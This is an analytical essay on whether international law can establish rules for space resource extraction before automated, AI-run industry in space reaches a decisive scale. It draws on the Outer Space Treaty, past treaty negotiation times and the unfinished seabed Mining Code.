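# Can treaties keep pace with AI-driven industry in space?

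## The law on space resources and the argument about timing

Space resources are the materials that people or machines could extract from the Moon, asteroids and other bodies beyond Earth. Water is usually the first candidate, because its hydrogen and oxygen make efficient rocket fuel and settlers would need it. Metals such as nickel, iron and platinum come next. Commercial extraction had not begun on a large scale when Osada surveyed the field in *Governance of Space Resources Activities* (2022).

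A treaty has governed what states and their companies do in space since 1967, but most states have accepted no binding rules on who may extract which resources or who should share in the proceeds. The worry is that negotiators could need decades to write such rules, and that automated industry in space, run by AI and perhaps able to build more of itself, could grow large before then. The first operators would then decide these questions in practice by extracting resources before the rules were agreed.

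### What the Outer Space Treaty requires

The Outer Space Treaty has 118 parties, according to Wikipedia's article *Outer Space Treaty*. Four of its seventeen articles, which United Nations (2002) reproduces in full, matter most for resource extraction.

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty allows every state to explore and use space on equal terms and to go to any part of any celestial body, provided it does so "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries". The article doesn't define "use" or "benefit", and Hobe and de Man (2017), in *National Appropriation of Outer Space and State Jurisdiction to Regulate the Exploitation*, find no explicit rule in it for dividing the proceeds of extraction.

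Under the non-appropriation rule in Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, no state may acquire the Moon or any other part of outer space as national territory by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by "any other means". A state therefore gains no title by planting a flag or by occupying a site for fifty years.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes a state internationally responsible for what its private firms do in space as well as for its own missions, and requires it to authorise and continually supervise those firms. A rule that binds the government therefore constrains its mining companies too.

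Under Article XI, states agree to inform the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists of the nature, conduct, locations and results of their activities "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", which leaves much to each state's judgement. The article does not require them to ask permission. None of the four articles settles who gets first choice of a site, for how long, or at what price.

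### The dispute over extracted material

Article II plainly prohibits a state from annexing a lunar crater, but lawyers disagree about whether it also prohibits a company from owning the ice it mines there.

Badreddine (2025), in *A Historical Perspective on Space Resource Exploitation*, makes a detailed case against ownership, and much of it turns on the word "appropriation". To appropriate something is ordinarily to take it as property, which covers more than ruling territory. If the word meant only sovereignty, Article II would forbid sovereignty by claim of sovereignty, and the drafters would have repeated themselves. They also had a narrower model to hand in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which bars new claims of territorial sovereignty in so many words. (Osada takes Article II to be modelled on that very clause, so the comparison is less decisive than it looks.)

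The negotiating record supports Badreddine's side, but it is ambiguous. In August 1966 the Belgian delegate noted that several delegations took non-appropriation to cover private property titles as well as sovereignty, and apparently no one contradicted this. France said it was satisfied that the treaty barred claims to both. But Australia had agreed with France that the draft did not make the bar on property clear, and the wording, which the General Assembly had settled in a 1963 declaration, did not change. Osada adds that the often-cited Belgian record is missing from the treaty's collected drafting papers.

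Lawyers disagree partly because their legal systems differ. In common law, as Osada explains, title to land descends from the Crown, so a ban on sovereignty already rules out private title. In civil-law countries such as France, property can exist without a sovereign, so a ban on sovereignty alone would not rule it out. Luxembourg's Council of State raised a related difficulty in 2017, when it advised on the country's space-mining bill. National law can let a person own ore without owning the land, but only because a sovereign rules the land and can grant that right, and no sovereign rules an asteroid. According to Badreddine, the Council concluded that the ownership of extracted material was unsettled and that the bill could not provide the promised legal certainty.

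The case for ownership starts from the difference between a place and the things in it. For example, a fishing crew owns its catch even though no state owns the high seas. Su (2022), in *Legal status of abiotic resources in outer space*, argues that Article II exists to prevent conflict over competing territorial claims and does not extend to extraction. On this reading, a company that removes ore and leaves has claimed no territory. The legal note *Non-Appropriation, No Problem* likewise treats Article II as a limit on sovereign claims to land. A later treaty, the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, offers some support because it forbids claims over the deep seabed "or its resources" (quoted by Hobe and de Man), while Article II does not mention resources.

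A weaker version of this case holds that international law permits whatever it does not clearly prohibit. The International Institute of Space Law, a professional body, reasoned that way in 2015. Osada notes that its 2016 background paper dropped the argument and relied instead on the freedom of use in Article I, subject to that article's condition about benefit. The sounder argument for mining therefore includes an obligation, though a vague one.

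The fishing analogy has its own flaw, because ore, unlike fish, does not replenish itself. A company could mine a small asteroid until nothing remained, and using the asteroid would then look much the same as appropriating it.

Hobe and de Man conclude that the treaty strictly forbids taking territory but is unclear about resources. That reading seems fair, because the drafters knew they were leaving a gap. In 1966 the French delegate asked whether "use" meant launching satellites or extracting minerals. The Soviet delegate replied that no activity on a celestial body could justify national appropriation. The delegate added that a treaty could deal only with the problems of its own day, and that any others would have to be solved later.

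Who benefits from a delay in agreeing new rules depends on which reading is correct. If Badreddine's account of the original treaty still holds, nobody can lawfully own extracted material until states change the rule, so delay benefits those who oppose mining. Su's reading would allow extraction to start without a new treaty, in which case delay benefits whoever is ready to mine first.

### Common heritage and allocation regimes

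Common heritage is the legal principle that an area and its resources belong to humankind as a whole and that someone must manage them for everyone's benefit. It goes further than Article I, which calls the exploration and use of space the "province of all mankind" but does not apply that phrase to space itself or its minerals. Badreddine similarly distinguishes *res communis omnium*, a thing open to everyone, from *res communis humanitatis*, a thing that humankind holds jointly. On the usual view, users may keep what they take from the first, as with fish. The Law of the Sea Convention applies common heritage to the deep seabed, and the Moon Agreement of 1979, which few states have ratified, applies it to the Moon.

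An allocation regime is a set of binding rules on who may extract what, where and on what terms, and who shares the proceeds. Treating space resources as common heritage requires such a regime, because humankind cannot issue licences itself. But states could also allocate sites by auction or by order of application without declaring anything common heritage. Su, for example, proposes that states avoid the question of ownership and coordinate miners through priority rights that attach to each stage of the work.

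In the United Nations' *Proposal for the establishment of a working group* (2019), Belgium and Greece listed the questions a regime would have to settle, including how exclusive a miner's rights should be, how large an area a claim may cover and for how long, what happens when claims compete, how states share the benefits, and which institution runs the system. They argued that national approaches, left to develop on their own, were bound to bring competing players into conflict.

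### How a treaty comes about, and why consensus slows it

A treaty is usually proposed, negotiated, adopted, signed and ratified before it enters into force, and detailed rules follow. The Outer Space Treaty went through nearly all of these stages quickly. Delegates negotiated the text in 1966 in the Legal Subcommittee of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, where states still discuss space law. The General Assembly adopted it on 19 December 1966, which fixed the wording but did not bind any state. States began to sign on 27 January 1967.

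A state that signs a treaty of this kind expresses an intention to be bound by it. It binds itself by ratifying the treaty under its own constitution, often with a vote in parliament. The United States, for example, signed the 1994 agreement on seabed mining "subject to ratification", according to a U.S. Senate document. A treaty enters into force, and so binds the states that have ratified it, usually after a set number of ratifications. The Outer Space Treaty needed five, including those of Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, and had them by 10 October 1967.

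The Outer Space Treaty entered into force less than ten months after its adoption. But it set out only principles, several of which states had already agreed in the declaration of 1963. A regime for allocating resources also needs a body to write detailed rules on fees, plot sizes, inspections and royalties, and miners cannot apply for anything until those rules exist. For the seabed, these rules are called the Mining Code, and the part on exploitation is unfinished.

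States also could not easily add an allocation regime to the existing treaty. Under Article XV, an amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties accept it, but it binds only the states that accept it. A mining state that disliked the new rules could refuse them and keep operating under the original text.

The UN space committee works by consensus, so a text goes forward only when no member objects. Any member can therefore hold up any clause, and a state that benefits from having no rules can keep objecting. The committee has grown from fewer than twenty members to 95 in 2019. Osada cites its size and diversity, along with commercial interests and the divide between richer and poorer states, as reasons why it has produced no binding instrument since the Moon Agreement. The committee has turned instead to soft law, which consists of principles or guidelines that states are expected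 to follow but that do not legally bind them. The United States negotiated the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for lunar exploration, outside the committee partly because it thought the committee was too slow.

Consensus has a second drawback. Negotiators who cannot agree on a point often choose a word that each side can read in its own way, and the disagreement returns when somebody has to write the detailed rules. "Use" and "appropriation" may be examples of such words.

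### The argument about timing

80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, a guide from an organisation that advises people on careers, gives a broad version of the argument. Early rules might shape a spacefaring civilisation as early constitutions have shaped countries. Or expansion might come in a burst, with self-replicating probes settling most of the places that anyone will ever settle, and nobody could easily reverse the choices made at launch. The guide itself calls this case very speculative. The version that concerns extraction is narrower and easier to test:

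1. A binding allocation regime takes decades.
2. Automated extraction could reach a decisive scale in less time than that, once it is feasible.
3. Later agreement cannot easily undo what the first arrivals take or occupy.
4. States could agree useful rules beforehand.

The conclusion is that rules must precede extraction. It also depends on an unlisted value judgement, that dividing resources by order of arrival would be worse than dividing them by agreement. Someone who thinks the first miners deserve what they find could accept all four premises without accepting the conclusion.

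The claim about decades holds only if the time is measured from the first serious proposal to the day when working rules bind the states able to mine, rather than to a treaty's entry into force. The causes of the delay must also persist. A mining boom might speed up negotiations if past ones were slow because nothing was at stake yet, but it would slow them further if the delay came from having so much at stake.

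Whether growth is fast enough to be decisive depends first on what "decisive" means, such as control of the best sites or a productive capacity that no rival could match. It then depends mainly on doubling time, the time an industry takes to double its productive capacity. A thousandfold expansion takes about ten doublings, which is ten years if capacity doubles every year and fifty if it doubles every five. Short doubling times seem to require high closure, where closure is the share of its own parts that a self-expanding industry can make without imports from Earth. With low closure, rocket deliveries would limit growth.

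Even if treaties are slow and industry is fast, negotiations that start early enough could still finish in time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a regime takes thirty years to establish and that extraction takes ten years to go from feasibility to decisive scale. States that begin negotiating on the day extraction becomes feasible finish twenty years too late. States that begin twenty-five years before that day finish five years after it, when mining is under way but the outcome is still open. Slow treaties and fast industry are therefore reasons not to wait. Timing also matters for any trigger clause, a treaty provision that starts a duty to make rules, or a deadline for making them, when a stated event occurs. The clause's usefulness depends on the warning time between that event and the point at which the allocation of resources is settled in practice. If the event is feasibility,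 the warning time in this example is ten years.

The claim that early gains are hard to undo needs a reason. One possibility is facts on the ground, meaning installations, occupation or working practices that later negotiators must accept or pay to change, whatever their legal status. Another is a first-mover advantage, a benefit that an actor has only because it began before others, if it compounds until nobody can catch up. Either could end in lock-in, where a state of affairs persists because changing it has become too costly, even if few would choose it afresh. Scarcity also matters, because a company that takes one of many good sites takes little from anyone else. For the harm to last, the gains must also be hard to tax or share afterwards, since a late treaty that redistributed the proceeds would repair much of the harm even if the installations stayed in place.

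Agreeing beforehand is the hardest task for negotiators. They would have to write useful rules for an industry that does not yet exist, and get the states most likely to win an unregulated race to sign. The rules would also have to hold once breaking them became profitable. There is some precedent for legislating ahead of events. *An International Legal Framework to Govern Space Natural Resources Exploitation* (Bouvet, 2012) describes space law as a Cold War attempt to frame activities before they occurred. The Soviet delegate's answer of 1966 points the other way. The premise that states can agree beforehand is also in tension with the premise that a regime takes decades, because the longer it takes, the earlier states must start and the less they will know when they do. Much therefore depends on how low the standard for "useful" is, and on whether soft law, or a binding rule far short of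 a full allocation regime, would meet it.

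## How long treaties on shared areas have taken

Eight agreements are the closest precedents for a regime on space resources. Seven govern places outside any state's undisputed territory. The eighth, the Montreal Protocol, protects the ozone layer, which every country shares.

In the table, "first proposal" means the first time a government or a meeting of governments formally proposed the kind of arrangement that the treaty became. Identifying it takes some judgement. Counting from the start of the last, successful effort instead would cut about ten years from the Antarctic Treaty's total and more than five from the Outer Space Treaty's. The three figures under "years between steps" cover the time from proposal to formal talks, from talks to adoption, and from adoption to entry into force.

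| Agreement | First proposal | Talks began | Adopted | In force | Years between steps | Total years | United States, Russia (or USSR) and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty (freezes territorial claims, bans military use) | Aug 1948 | Jun 1958 | Dec 1959 | Jun 1961 | 9.8 / 1.5 / 1.6 | 12.9 | All joined, China in 1983 |
| Outer Space Treaty (principles, no annexation, no nuclear weapons in orbit) | Sep 1960 | Jul 1966 | Dec 1966 | Oct 1967 | 5.8 / 0.4 / 0.8 | 7.0 | All joined, China in 1983 |
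| Moon Agreement (common heritage, with a mining regime to follow) | mid-1970 | Apr 1972 | Dec 1979 | Jul 1984 | 1.8 / 7.7 / 4.6 | 14.0 | None joined |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (ocean zones, seabed licensing) | Aug 1967 | Dec 1973 | Apr 1982 | Nov 1994 | 6.3 / 8.4 / 12.5 | 27.2 | Russia and China joined, the United States did not |
| Antarctic minerals convention (mining by licence) | Jul 1981 | Jun 1982 | Jun 1988 | Never | 0.9 / 6.0 / – | – | None ratified |
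| Madrid Protocol (bans mining in Antarctica) | Oct 1989 | Nov 1990 | Oct 1991 | Jan 1998 | 1.1 / 0.9 / 6.3 | 8.3 | All joined |
| Montreal Protocol (cuts ozone-destroying chemicals) | Apr 1983 | Dec 1986 | Sep 1987 | Jan 1989 | 3.6 / 0.8 / 1.3 | 5.7 | All joined, China in 1991 |
| High-seas biodiversity agreement, or BBNJ (protected areas, shared benefits from marine genes) | Feb 2006 | Sep 2018 | Jun 2023 | Jan 2026 | 12.6 / 4.8 / 2.6 | 19.9 | China joined; at entry into force the United States had only signed and Russia had stayed out |

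Four of the eight agreements in the table went from talks to adoption in eighteen months or less, and the other four took from almost five years to more than eight.

### The Antarctic Treaty

By the 1940s seven states claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. In 1948 the United States suggested running the continent jointly with the claimants. Most claimants refused, and the Soviet Union, which had not been invited, announced in 1950 that it would not recognise any settlement made without it. The idea made no progress for most of a decade.

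During the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research programme, twelve countries set up Antarctic stations, often without regard to who claimed the ground. The Soviet Union made clear that its people would stay when the programme ended, so the claimants now faced a rival superpower on land they regarded as theirs. In May 1958 President Eisenhower invited the other eleven countries to negotiate, and all accepted. Diplomats from the twelve countries held about sixty closed preparatory meetings in Washington before the formal conference, which opened in October 1959 and took six weeks.

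They succeeded largely because they avoided the question of ownership. As Dembling and Arons (1967) point out in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty*, the treaty bars new claims but does not require anyone to renounce an existing one. Claimants could keep their claims on paper, while others remained free to ignore them. The treaty does not mention minerals, because any rule about who could license a mine would have reopened the dispute over who owned the land.

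### Seven months for the Outer Space Treaty

The Outer Space Treaty was faster still, although governments had been preparing for it since 1959. That year a temporary UN committee warned that claims to exclusive rights over celestial bodies could cause serious problems, and suggested some form of international administration. But the committee did not expect settlement or extensive extraction soon, so it gave these issues no priority. In September 1960, Eisenhower proposed a ban on national appropriation to the General Assembly. The Assembly adopted the principle in a 1961 resolution and again in its 1963 declaration, the same year that the nuclear test ban treaty outlawed nuclear explosions in space. Dembling and Arons, two NASA lawyers, judged that a general consensus existed more than two and a half years before the decisive talks.

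Those talks had a deadline, which earlier ones had lacked. The United States and the Soviet Union were both preparing to land people on the Moon, and the delegates wanted rules before either arrived. On 7 May, Johnson (1966) said in *Statement by the President on the Need for a Treaty Governing Exploration*, "We should not lose time." Four days later the American ambassador to the UN, Arthur Goldberg, took a twelve-point outline to the Soviet mission, according to his letter in the United Nations' *Draft Treaty Governing the Exploration of the Moon and Other Celestial Bodies* (1966). The Soviet foreign minister replied on 30 May with four principles that looked much the same. Both governments submitted full drafts on 16 June. The Soviet side had wanted to wait for the Assembly's autumn session, but on 17 June it offered to start before the American date of 12 July.

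The United Nations' *Interim Report by the Chairman* (1966) counts fifteen meetings between 12 July and 4 August. A working group accepted nine texts in eight days. These included the ban on national appropriation, which took only a few minutes of debate because the American and Soviet wordings were almost identical. The United States conceded that the treaty should cover all of outer space instead of celestial bodies alone, and in return the Soviet Union agreed to consider American clauses on reporting and access.

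The delegates also saved time by leaving issues out. Belgium's delegate argued that the subcommittee should address only essential and urgent issues. The delegates gave liability for damage and the return of astronauts one broad article each, and left for later the detailed treaties on both subjects, which the subcommittee had worked on for years. The U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* lists four legal problems still open on 30 November, among them the definition of outer space and the rules for permitted uses. Eight days later, President Johnson announced agreement on a treaty that does not define outer space.

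The United Arab Republic (now Egypt) proposed that space powers commit to giving other countries the facilities to take part in space activities and benefit from them. The chairman's report lists the proposal among the texts that were not agreed, and the final treaty contains no such duty. At the Senate hearings of 1967, Senators Fulbright and Gore asked Goldberg whether Article I, which refers to the benefit of all countries, would oblige the United States to share its communications satellites. He answered that the article stated general goals and that particular satellites would need separate agreements. The Foreign Relations Committee then recorded its understanding that the article left the United States free to decide how it shared the benefits of its space activities. States seem to have accepted the benefit clause so quickly because it did not commit any of them to a payment.

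### The Montreal Protocol

Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Finland, Norway and Sweden proposed international controls in 1983, but governments could not agree on them for two years. The United States had already banned most CFC sprays and wanted others to do the same. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which its producers could accept. The Vienna Convention of 1985 therefore provided for research and cooperation but did not require cuts in CFCs.

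Two months after governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, publicly supported international limits on them. Talks on a protocol opened that December and ended nine months later with a commitment to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

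The Montreal Protocol matters here because real money was at stake and because, in a sense, it divides up CFC use by allotting each country a shrinking amount. Each industrial country had to cut by the same percentage from its own 1986 level, so existing users kept their relative positions and negotiators did not have to bargain over shares from scratch. Poorer countries with low consumption got ten extra years. Entry into force required eleven ratifications representing two-thirds of world consumption, so a few small states could not hold it up, and restrictions on trade with outsiders made it costly to stay out. In 1990 the parties returned to the harder question of who would pay for poorer countries to switch, and set up a fund. China and India joined after that.

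Space mining has no equivalent of the 1986 baseline because nobody has a record of extraction to measure cuts against. A formula based on past use would give everything to the first operators.

### Twenty years for the high seas

The high-seas biodiversity agreement covers the nearly two-thirds of the ocean that lies beyond any country's jurisdiction. The General Assembly set up a working group in 2004. At the group's first meeting, in 2006, the European Union called for a new treaty. The United States, Russia and Japan, among others, doubted the need for one.

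The hardest dispute was over marine genetic resources, meaning organisms whose genes might yield drugs or industrial enzymes. Developing countries wanted to treat them as common heritage and share the profits. Several richer countries, whose laboratories and research ships would do most of the collecting, relied on the freedom of the high seas. The argument over lunar ice is similar. In 2011 the two largest groups agreed to negotiate a single package, which included marine protected areas and environmental assessments for the European Union, and benefit-sharing and technology for developing countries. This got the process moving, but it also meant that nobody could settle the easier subjects until the hardest one was ready.

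The Assembly decided in 2015 to write a treaty. A preparatory committee met in 2016 and 2017, and the formal conference opened in September 2018. The pandemic then delayed it by two years. Delegates reached agreement in March 2023 and adopted the text in June, though Russia dissociated itself from the consensus. The sixtieth ratification came in September 2025, and the agreement entered into force on 17 January 2026.

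After two decades, states had agreed that there would be payments but had fixed only a provisional amount. Developed countries that join must pay an annual sum into a fund, calculated from their dues under the agreement. A later conference of the parties is to decide how to share monetary benefits beyond that.

### Which explanations fit

The consensus rule only partly explains how long these treaties took, because how much a veto slows talks depends on whether a country has a reason to use it. The UN space committee wrote both the Outer Space Treaty and the Moon Agreement by consensus, but the first took five months and the second nearly eight years. The high-seas conference could have put its text to a two-thirds vote, but its delegates still sought consensus, presumably because a treaty achieves little if the countries with the ships and laboratories oppose it.

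The number of negotiating states does matter, and the space committee grew from 28 members to 47 between those two treaties. But Antarctica offers a cleaner comparison. Roughly the same group of states, also deciding by consensus, spent six years negotiating how to license mining and then eleven months negotiating a ban on it, even though the group had grown from about twenty states to twenty-six. The comparison is imperfect, because the states had already learned the subject during those six years and the licensing convention had collapsed when Australia and France refused to ratify it. Still, it is evidence against explaining the pace of negotiations by the number of states or the voting rules alone.

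The amount of money at stake does not reliably predict how long talks take. The ozone talks were quick even though a profitable industry stood to lose its product. The Moon talks were slow, although nobody was earning anything there or expected to for decades. Disagreement over who will get the money seems to slow delegates down, even when the money is only a prospect. A small group of producers can even speed up talks if they decide that a common rule suits them, as CFC producers did.

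The leading powers supported all four quick agreements by the time the text was ready. Their support may be necessary for a quick agreement, but it is hard to use for prediction because it is partly what needs explaining. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on non-appropriation in 1966 because it took away nothing either could already do and protected each of them if the other reached the Moon first.

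The table best fits the remaining explanation, that treaties forbidding an activity are faster than treaties dividing the gains from it. The four quick texts ban something, freeze something or require everyone to cut back by a formula. The four slow ones all try to settle who may take a resource and who shares in it, or at least to establish the principle for doing so. A ban is likely to be faster because it makes the same demand of everyone and needs few numbers and little administration, whereas each share or fee in a division creates an identifiable loser. However, the quick treaties were quick partly because their drafters left out questions of division, so the pattern doesn't show that drafting the slow treaties as bans would have achieved the same aims sooner.

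### What larger samples show

Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, called systematic work on negotiating times "seriously lacking" and assembled data on 170 agreements to begin filling the gap. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, analysed 168 agreements and found that when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, security agreements took longer to negotiate and other agreements took less time.

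The most detailed figures are for trade. *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (Moser and Rose, 2012) covers 88 regional trade agreements between 1988 and 2009, which took an average of 28 months from the announcement of talks to the deal. The paper uses a Cox model, a standard statistical method for durations, to estimate how each factor changes the chance that talks still under way will finish at any given moment. Its coefficients imply that doubling the number of partners lowers that chance by about 36 per cent, and that including more than one region roughly halves it. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner.

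If the same relationship held for the UN space committee, its growth from 28 members in 1966 to 95 in 2019 would have cut the chance of concluding an agreement by more than half. This extrapolates far beyond trade deals with a handful of partners, and the sample leaves out talks that failed. Moser and Rose also list the worldwide trade rounds. The first, in 1947, had 23 participants and took six months. The Uruguay Round had 123 and took 91 months, and the Doha Round had 153 and was still unfinished after more than ten years. They describe duration as growing consistently with participation, but in their table 38 countries finished the 1950–51 round in seven months, while 26 countries needed 22 months a decade later. The agenda also grew over the decades.

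*On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* supports that suspicion, linking additional provisions in trade agreements to significantly longer negotiation and ratification. Mining rights that would last indefinitely could also slow negotiations. In a random sample from several issue areas, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with an end date and other short-term agreements. They reason that negotiators hold out longer when they expect to live with the result for longer. States that want a space regime soon might therefore do better to agree on one that lasts twenty years than one that lasts indefinitely, though they would have to renew it.

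This makes it plausible that a large, detailed and permanent regime would take a long time to set up. But an average of 28 months is far short of decades, and the evidence for a contrast between banning and dividing still comes mainly from the eight cases.

### Hindsight and urgency

Eight cases are a small sample, anyone who chooses them already knows how they turned out, and famous treaties are not typical. Cases outside the table fit the pattern only partly. The space committee began discussing the return of astronauts and liability for damage in 1962. States adopted the agreement on astronauts in 1967 but the one on liability only in 1971. This fits a narrower version of the pattern, in which states are slow to agree on who pays even when there is no resource to divide. Radio frequencies fit the pattern badly. They are a clear example of dividing a shared resource, yet the International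 Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that manages them, revises their allocation at conferences every three or four years. It can do so because it is an existing institution with an agreed procedure, so the slow part may be creating the first regime more than dividing the resource.

Talks may also have been slow simply because governments felt no urgency. The table gives this objection a good deal of support. Nearly ten of the Antarctic Treaty's thirteen years, almost six of the Outer Space Treaty's seven, and more than twelve of the high seas treaty's twenty passed before formal talks began. Governments were mostly declining to start during those years. They finished talks in months when a Moon landing was near or a hole had appeared in the ozone layer.

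Urgency has helped less, however, when states had to divide something. In the 1970s many governments expected commercial seabed mining within years, yet the law of the sea conference took more than eight years to adopt a text, which took another twelve to enter into force. The Antarctic Treaty states resolved in 1981 to conclude a minerals regime as a matter of urgency, but took seven years to adopt one, and it never took effect. In both cases, the shares under negotiation became more valuable as mining seemed to get closer. The approach of the Moon landings did not create this problem, because both superpowers wanted the same rule before either knew who would get there first. The timing of a push for a treaty may matter more than its strength. Urgency seems to help while the likely winners are still uncertain, and much less once some states can see that delay favours them.

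States have agreed on bans, freezes on existing disputes, broad principles, and equal cuts from a known baseline within about eighteen months of opening talks. New systems of licences, shares and payments have taken longer, and it is roughly right that they take decades if counted from the first proposal. Counted from the opening of formal talks, the three slow agreements that entered into force took about seven, twelve and twenty-one years. At that pace, a space regime whose talks opened in 2027 would bind its first parties between 2034 and 2048, with the detailed licensing rules still to come. The United States, which has more capacity in space than any other country, has ratified none of the three agreements.

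## The seabed mining rules that remain unfinished

The deep seabed is the closest precedent for mining in space. It lies beyond every state's territory, and only a few countries have had the technology to reach its metals. Governments began work on the rules in 1967, before anyone had mined it, and have not finished. The Law of the Sea Convention created the International Seabed Authority to license mining in "the Area", the Convention's name for the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. The Authority now has more than 170 members.

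Most of the interest is in polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that lie loose on the seabed and contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Companies most want to mine the field in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, in the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico.

### From Pardo's speech to the 1982 Convention

On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, told a committee of the General Assembly that the advanced countries would soon be able to mine and arm the deep seabed, and would divide it among themselves unless states first agreed otherwise. He wanted states to declare the seabed the common heritage of mankind and set up an international agency to run it, with the proceeds going first to poor countries. He estimated that if the agency existed by 1970, it would collect about $6 billion a year by 1975.

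The Assembly acted quickly on the principle, passing two nonbinding resolutions. In 1969 it called on states not to exploit the area until a regime existed, although most industrial countries voted against this. In 1970 it declared the seabed and its resources common heritage, by 108 votes to none.

The conference that was to turn the principle into a treaty opened in December 1973. It handled the whole law of the sea as one package, so agreements on fishing zones and shipping straits had to wait for agreement on the seabed. Developing countries wanted the new Authority to do the mining itself, while industrial countries wanted it only to license any qualified applicant. In 1976 Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, backed a compromise known as the parallel system. A company applying for a site would survey an area large enough for two mines and split it into two parts of equal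 value. The Authority would pick one part and reserve it for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Since the applicant didn't know which part it would keep, it had good reason to divide the area fairly.

Most of the remaining argument was about the terms, which went into Part XI of the Convention. For about 25 years, a formula would cap the total nickel output of seabed mines at roughly the growth in world demand over the five years before mining began, plus 60 per cent of the growth after that. Canada, a rich country with a large nickel industry, joined poorer producers in pressing for the cap, which protected mines on land. Contractors would also have to sell their mining technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if it could not buy the equivalent on the open market.

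President Reagan ordered a review of the draft in 1981, when the other delegations thought they were nearly done. His government objected to the production cap, the duty to transfer technology, the lack of a guaranteed American say in the Authority's decisions, and a clause under which later amendments could bind the United States without its consent. The conference made only small concessions. In April 1982 it adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union abstained.

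### National laws and pioneer investors

The industrial states had already prepared an alternative by passing laws that let each government license its own nationals to mine the international seabed. The United States passed its Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in June 1980, and West Germany, Britain, France, the Soviet Union and Japan had similar laws by the end of 1982. In 1984 eight Western-aligned states agreed not to license sites that overlapped with one another's. The commission preparing the Authority's work declared such licensing illegal.

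Congress meant the American Act as a stopgap until a treaty arrived. The Act disclaimed any sovereignty over the seabed, allowed no commercial mining before 1988 and taxed minerals to build a fund for sharing revenue. Perera (2026) points out in *THE ORE WITHOUT A COMMON COURT*, a newsletter essay, that the tax lapsed after ten years, in June 1990, but the power to issue permits had no end date. A company that mines under the Act today would therefore owe nothing to the fund.

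The conference had tried to keep the early investors inside the treaty. Consortia of Western firms had spent heavily on exploration in the 1970s, and one of them lifted several hundred tonnes of nodules in a 1978 trial. A resolution adopted with the Convention therefore protected "pioneer investors", the states and companies that had spent at least $30 million on seabed work before 1983, or before 1985 for developing countries. A registered pioneer received the sole right to explore up to 150,000 square kilometres and priority when the Authority authorised production. It had to give back half of that area over time.

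The offer attracted state-backed programmes. India registered in 1987, followed by France, Japan and the Soviet Union, and later by China, South Korea and a group of mainly East European states. The resolution had also been written to accommodate the four Western private consortia, but these firms, whose governments were the most hostile to Part XI, stayed with national licences.

### The 1994 Agreement

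Ratifications came slowly, almost all from developing countries, which faced paying for an Authority with no mines to regulate and without the richest states as members. In 1990 the UN Secretary-General opened informal talks on changing Part XI. The sixtieth ratification, in November 1993, meant the Convention would enter into force a year later, which gave the talks a deadline. The General Assembly adopted the new text on 28 July 1994, less than four months before the Convention took effect.

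Its title describes it as an agreement on "implementation", but it disapplied much of Part XI and prevails wherever the two conflict.

| Subject | Part XI as adopted in 1982 | After the 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Cap on seabed nickel for about 25 years | No cap, but limits on subsidies |
| Technology | Contractors must sell it to the Enterprise if it cannot buy elsewhere | No duty to sell; the Enterprise uses the open market or joint ventures |
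| The Enterprise | Member states finance its first mine | No duty to finance it; it starts through joint ventures |
| Fees | $1 million a year from the signing of a contract, plus charges on production | No annual fee before production; rates comparable to those for mining on land |
| Decisions | Majorities of the 36-member Council, or consensus on some matters | Groups of states with particular interests can block decisions; a seat for the largest economy |
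| Later changes | A review conference could bind every member | No such conference |

The Agreement kept the ban on national claims, the common heritage principle, the reserved sites and the duty to share benefits. Germany, Japan, France, Britain and Russia joined within three years. The United States signed the Agreement, but the Senate has never voted on it. When members filled Council vacancies in July 2026, Italy took a seat on the understanding that it would give up the seat to the United States if it joined.

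The episode is an awkward precedent because it shows reluctant mining powers that they can gain by refusing a treaty. Industrial states held out for twelve years and got nearly everything they had asked for, yet the most powerful of them still didn't join. Developing countries gave up terms that had kept other states out of the treaty and earned no money, because nobody was mining. They might have bargained harder if mining companies had already been paying royalties, although those companies would also have had more to defend.

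### Thirty years of the Mining Code

The Authority then had to write the detailed rules. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026), an independent record of the talks, lists three sets of exploration rules, which members adopted for nodules in July 2000, for polymetallic sulphides (deposits around hot vents) in May 2010 and for cobalt-rich crusts on underwater mountains in July 2012.

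Exploration was easier to regulate than mining because it produces nothing that anyone has to share. A contractor gets the sole right to survey a site for fifteen years, and priority if it later applies to mine there. The Authority has in effect given out sites in order of application, and 21 contractors now hold them. This shows that states can allocate sites long before they agree on how to share the proceeds.

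The Authority has been drafting the exploitation rules since 2014, according to Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority*. The Council first worked from a single consolidated text in March 2024. It completed a second reading in July 2025 and was on the third revision a year later. The rules have to cover royalties, inspections, environmental limits, liability and who counts as the operator, and the 36-member Council must adopt them by consensus.

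### What the July 2026 session settled

The Council met in Kingston, Jamaica, for two weeks in July 2026, and then the Assembly of all members met for a week. Delegates made progress on test mining, regional environmental plans and rules to stop one company from accumulating too many sites. They agreed to put protection for whistle-blowers in a general policy instead of the exploitation rules, but have not finished that policy.

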